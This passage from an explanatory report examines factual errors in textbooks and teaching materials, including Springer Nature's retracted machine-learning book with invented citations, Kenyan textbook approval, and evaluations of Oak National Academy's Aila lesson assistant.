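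The failure at Farnsley follows an old pattern in which somebody copies material from an unreliable source, nobody checks it properly, and a parent finds the mistake. These cases don't provide an error rate to compare with those of AI tools, because nobody has counted the false claims in both kinds of material in the same way. They do suggest that a school shouldn't assume a map is correct just because it has been published.

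### The machine-learning textbook with invented references

In April 2025 Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, released *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, an introductory textbook that sold for $169. The book was for adults rather than schoolchildren, but it shows that an established publisher can release a text with parts that appear to be AI-generated.

A reader suspicious of the references in a Springer Nature book tipped off Retraction Watch, which covers the withdrawal of faulty research. Its journalists checked 18 of the book's 46 citations. *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* reported that two thirds of the 18 either did not exist or had substantial errors. Three researchers confirmed that works listed under their names were fake or badly misdescribed.

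Springer Nature told the journalists that its policy requires "full human oversight" of submissions and that authors must declare any use of AI beyond basic copy editing, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The book contained no such declaration. The company's spokesperson did not comment on how its editors make sure authors follow the policy.

A declaration is useful when an author is honest and knows the rule, but it doesn't help an editor identify an author who stays silent. The author, Govindakumar Madhavan, who runs an AI company, did not respond to a request for comment about the retraction. Nobody has established exactly how the invented references came about, but AI is the most likely source because such references are common in text from language models.

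Readers and librarians also acted before the publisher had finished retracting the book. Yung En Chee, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, asked the university's library on 2 July to pause access to the book or to seek an explanation or a refund. The library had removed it from its catalogue by 14 July. Retraction Watch reported that Springer Nature was by then retracting the book, about two weeks after the first story. People had accessed the book 3,782 times by late June.

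The publisher's own investigation could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references, more than the journalists had found, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025). In the retraction notice, the publisher wrote that it and the series editor no longer had confidence in the book's reliability. It marked every chapter as retracted but left the book's page online, so anyone who looks up the title can see what happened, which isn't possible when a school just tears out faulty pages.

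Tim Kersjes, Springer Nature's head of research integrity for resolutions, said the company was reviewing the case to "understand what went wrong". The retraction notice explained why the publisher had lost confidence in the book, but not how it had passed editing. It may have passed because nobody looked up the references.

Even a very small check would probably have exposed this book. Because 25 of its 46 references could not be verified, an editor who looked up five at random would have had a better than 98% chance of finding at least one of them. Spot checks work much less well when errors are rare. If exactly 15 of the 450 references in Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan were false, someone would have had to look up about 80 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

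### Other books and the limits of asking authors

AI Incident Database's *Springer Nature* page describes allegations about a book other than the machine-learning textbook. Several researchers reportedly found that it cited journals that do not exist. A reader commenting on the retraction story quoted passages, with page numbers, from an Elsevier book on electric vehicles. One began "Certainly, here's an extended version of the proposed approach", which is how a chatbot opens a reply. If the quotation is accurate, proofreading should have caught that sentence.

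Commercial publishers have had similar trouble. According to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026), readers in May 2026 found hallucinated citations and source material in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Two months earlier, Hachette had withdrawn a forthcoming horror novel over suspected AI use. The author denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book. If that is true, asking the author for a declaration would not have been enough, because the author may not have known about the AI use.

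Readers, not publishers, flagged the references in the textbook and in Rosenbaum's book. Editors may catch other such errors before publication, but a rejected manuscript seldom makes the news. Retraction Watch's *Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference* reported in November 2025 that tips about fake references "have skyrocketed", so a growing number seem to be getting published. Part of the increase in tips may come from readers who have learned to look for fake references.

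Another commenter on the retraction story said that fake references now turned up almost weekly in peer review, and proposed requiring a web link or standard identifier for every reference. This would make checking quicker, but somebody would still have to open the links, as Alaska's false citations showed.

### What Kenyan publishers and officials have done

Kenya's government buys textbooks for public schools. Publishers have supplied more than 200 million since 2018, and the policy is one book per learner in each subject, according to Kiarie Kamau, head of the Kenya Publishers Association. A false statement in one approved book could therefore reach a large share of the country's students.

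In September 2026, Kenyan publishers said they were increasingly encountering authors who relied on AI tools to generate content, Osano reported in *Publishers sound alarm over AI-generated textbooks*. Their warning concerns manuscripts and does not measure errors in finished books. Publishers can reject a poor AI-written manuscript if they recognise it, so the warning is partly a sign that the first check is working, although manuscripts that raise no concerns are harder to assess.

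Shortly before, the publisher Andrew Maina had told the audience at a book launch in the town of Thika, "If AI has written the entire book, then say so" (Charles, 2026, *Publishers call for responsible AI use in writing*). Maina accepted AI for research assistance, editing and developing ideas, but said that many writers had become lazy and relied on it entirely. He was talking about books in general, and the main concern at the event was originality rather than accuracy. Textbook editors could at least use honest labels to identify which manuscripts need fact-checking from the first page.

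Publishers are not against AI. Nation's *How AI and textbook tenders are reshaping Kenyan publishing* reported in 2025 that Kamau welcomed it, and listed editing, proofreading and quality assurance among the jobs AI already does well. The article gave no measurements to support this, and a language model used to check text may accept another model's false claims.

The Kenya Institute of Curriculum Development (KICD), the state body that approves textbooks, has focused on books that bypass its review. Some were labelled "Approved by KICD" without having met its standards, according to The Standard's *KICD issues stern warning against illegal textbooks flooding schools*. One was a computer studies book for first-graders with content beyond their level. In October 2026, KICD again warned schools about unauthorised textbooks, and publishers promised to pursue offenders with the copyright board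 and the police, according to Nyaundi's *KICD warns schools over unauthorised textbooks*. In November, KICD warned about unapproved assessment books. Some sellers had no professional qualifications and were just reproducing teachers' materials, according to Kihaki's *KICD warns parents against unapproved CBE assessment books*.

These warnings were mainly about missing approval and copying, not AI. They are relevant because an approval process protects only the students whose schools and parents buy approved books. AI makes unapproved books cheaper to write, and publishers can print a false approval stamp on the cover at no extra cost.

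### Marketplaces where nobody edits first

Many teachers get worksheets from other teachers. On Teachers Pay Teachers, the best-known American marketplace, teachers upload their own resources and set a price, and buyers can leave ratings. The seller is responsible for the content. No one does the job of a subject editor, so the first independent person to read a worksheet closely may be a teacher who has already paid for it.

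Ratings are a poor substitute for fact-checking. A buyer can easily judge whether a worksheet is attractive and kept a class busy, but a false date the buyer didn't notice won't lower the score. Quality was already a problem before chatbots. In 2019 Morgan Polikoff and Jennifer Dean published a study of more than 300 popular high school English resources from three websites, including Teachers Pay Teachers. Expert reviewers judged nearly two thirds of them not worth using or probably not worth using. The reviewers rated overall quality, so this figure is not an error rate.

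The Week's *When bots write books* reports that the journalist Kashmir Hill found an error-filled, AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon's open marketplace, and that its supposed author had published nine other books in the same week, more than anyone could research and check in that time.

In September 2023, Amazon began requiring people who use its self-publishing service to tell the company if a book contains AI-generated text or images. It also limited how many new titles an account could release in a day. But it did not require sellers to tell buyers, so a teacher choosing between two books of science worksheets would not have seen what either seller had declared.

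### AI inside publishers' products

Some publishers now sell their own AI features. Pearson was among the companies adding them to textbooks by July 2024, according to *70,000 students are already using AI textbooks* (Lazzaro, 2024). Publishers have an advantage over general chatbots because they own large collections of edited text that a language model can draw on.

An editor can read every sentence of a printed chapter before it goes on sale, but nobody can read in advance every answer that a publisher's study assistant will give. The publisher's reputation for accuracy comes from its edited books, and students may reasonably assume that the assistant's answers are just as reliable.

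Wilkins reports in *South Korea's Experiment in AI Textbooks Ends in Disaster* that the South Korean government and industry partnered to introduce 76 AI textbooks, and that the programme ended after four months. Wilkins calls the books AI-generated, but their main selling point was software that adapted lessons to each student. One complaint was that the books had been "hastily put together". The case is better evidence about rushing a product into schools than about hallucination.

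### A lesson assistant built on checked lessons

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides free lessons for schools in England, has published more about its AI tool, Aila, than most companies have about theirs. Aila helps teachers write lesson plans, slides, worksheets and quizzes. It uses Oak's thousands of existing lessons, which subject specialists wrote and checked, as source material.

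Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official record from December 2024, describes how the software drafts a lesson plan. A teacher enters a subject and title, and the software searches about 10,000 existing lessons for similar ones. The teacher can choose one as the basis for the new lesson, and a language model (GPT-4o at the time) then works within that content. The model writes the plan one section at a time, and the teacher accepts or changes each section before moving on.

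This should prevent many errors, but not in every lesson, because choosing an existing lesson is optional and an unusual topic may have no suitable one. A separate language model screens each plan for unsafe or toxic content, but not for false facts. The record also lists "bias or misinformation" as a risk, but the safeguard it describes is a system for monitoring bias.

According to Oak National Academy's *AI experiments*, Aila's lessons contain no pictures, though teachers can add their own afterwards. Aila would therefore not have produced a map like Farnsley's, but a teacher could add a diagram from an image generator after all of Oak's checks.

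#### Accuracy claims and what Oak tested

Oak National Academy promotes Aila as more accurate than general AI tools because it draws on vetted lessons, and its website quotes a teacher who says, "I have faith in [Aila]" for that reason. The teacher's reasoning is sound up to a point, but faith also leads people to stop checking.

The best-known figure behind the claim comes from government research, not from a test of Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Oak's own staff, cites this research, in which supplying a good collection of content raised a model's accuracy from 67% to 92%, removing about three quarters of the errors. At 92% accuracy, a worksheet with 25 answers would still have two wrong on average, though Aila's accuracy may be higher or lower.

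Clark and colleagues used a language model to score 4,985 of Aila's lessons on 24 benchmarks, including whether the answers to questions were factual. But their comparison with human judgment covered whether the wrong options in multiple-choice questions were close enough to the right one to be challenging, not whether the answers were factual.

For that comparison, experienced teachers on Oak's staff rated 311 questions from 1 to 5. The automatic judge gave the same score as the teacher only 19% of the time. This rose to 27% after the researchers rewrote its instructions using the teachers' explanations. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the teachers rose from 0.17 to 0.32.

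Even the better figure is low, and it is probably too high, because the researchers improved the instructions by studying some of the same 311 questions they later used to measure the improvement. The judge was usually harsher than the teachers, which is the safer error because a teacher can dismiss a false alarm. Factual accuracy might be easier for it to judge than quiz difficulty, but its factual scores are weak evidence that Aila's lessons are accurate until someone compares them with scores from people who looked up the answers.

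#### What the trials measured

In autumn 2025, independent researchers randomly assigned teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds at 86 schools to use or avoid the AI lesson planner Aila for ten weeks. The Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, roughly 49 minutes less than the other group's 3.3 hours, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse than the other group's.

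The 24% saving is a little puzzling, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons. If those lessons took an average amount of time to prepare, eliminating all the work on them would have cut total preparation time by only about 7%. Lessons planned from scratch take longer than most, which may explain part of the gap. Teachers also recorded their own time in diaries and knew which group they were in.

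The finding on quality is reassuring but provides little evidence about false facts. Both groups could use other AI tools, so the study did not compare AI use with no AI use. Many teachers also adapted what Aila produced, and the judges assessed the teachers' resources, not the raw output. The judges may have rated a lesson as good overall without checking each claim in it.

An earlier trial had the same limitation. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that science teachers who used ChatGPT cut their planning time by 31%, from 81.5 minutes a week to 56.2, with no apparent loss of quality. The panel that judged quality did consider scientific accuracy, but it consisted of five teachers who looked at 15 sets of resources from each group, according to the Research Schools Network's *Should we use AI to plan our lessons*. With a check of that size, the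 panel could easily miss errors that a tool introduced into one lesson in 20.

The trial of ChatGPT also found no visible drop in quality, even though ChatGPT has no library of vetted lessons. Teachers may have corrected the drafts well, or both panels may have been too small or too general to detect a difference. Either way, the trials don't show that building a tool on checked content makes the finished lessons more accurate.

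In the Aila trial, newer teachers and those less confident in their subject benefited most. They have the most to gain from a source that specialists have checked, but they are also the least likely to notice when the language model departs from it. The Education Endowment Foundation still advises teachers to check AI-generated materials, including Aila's, for accuracy.
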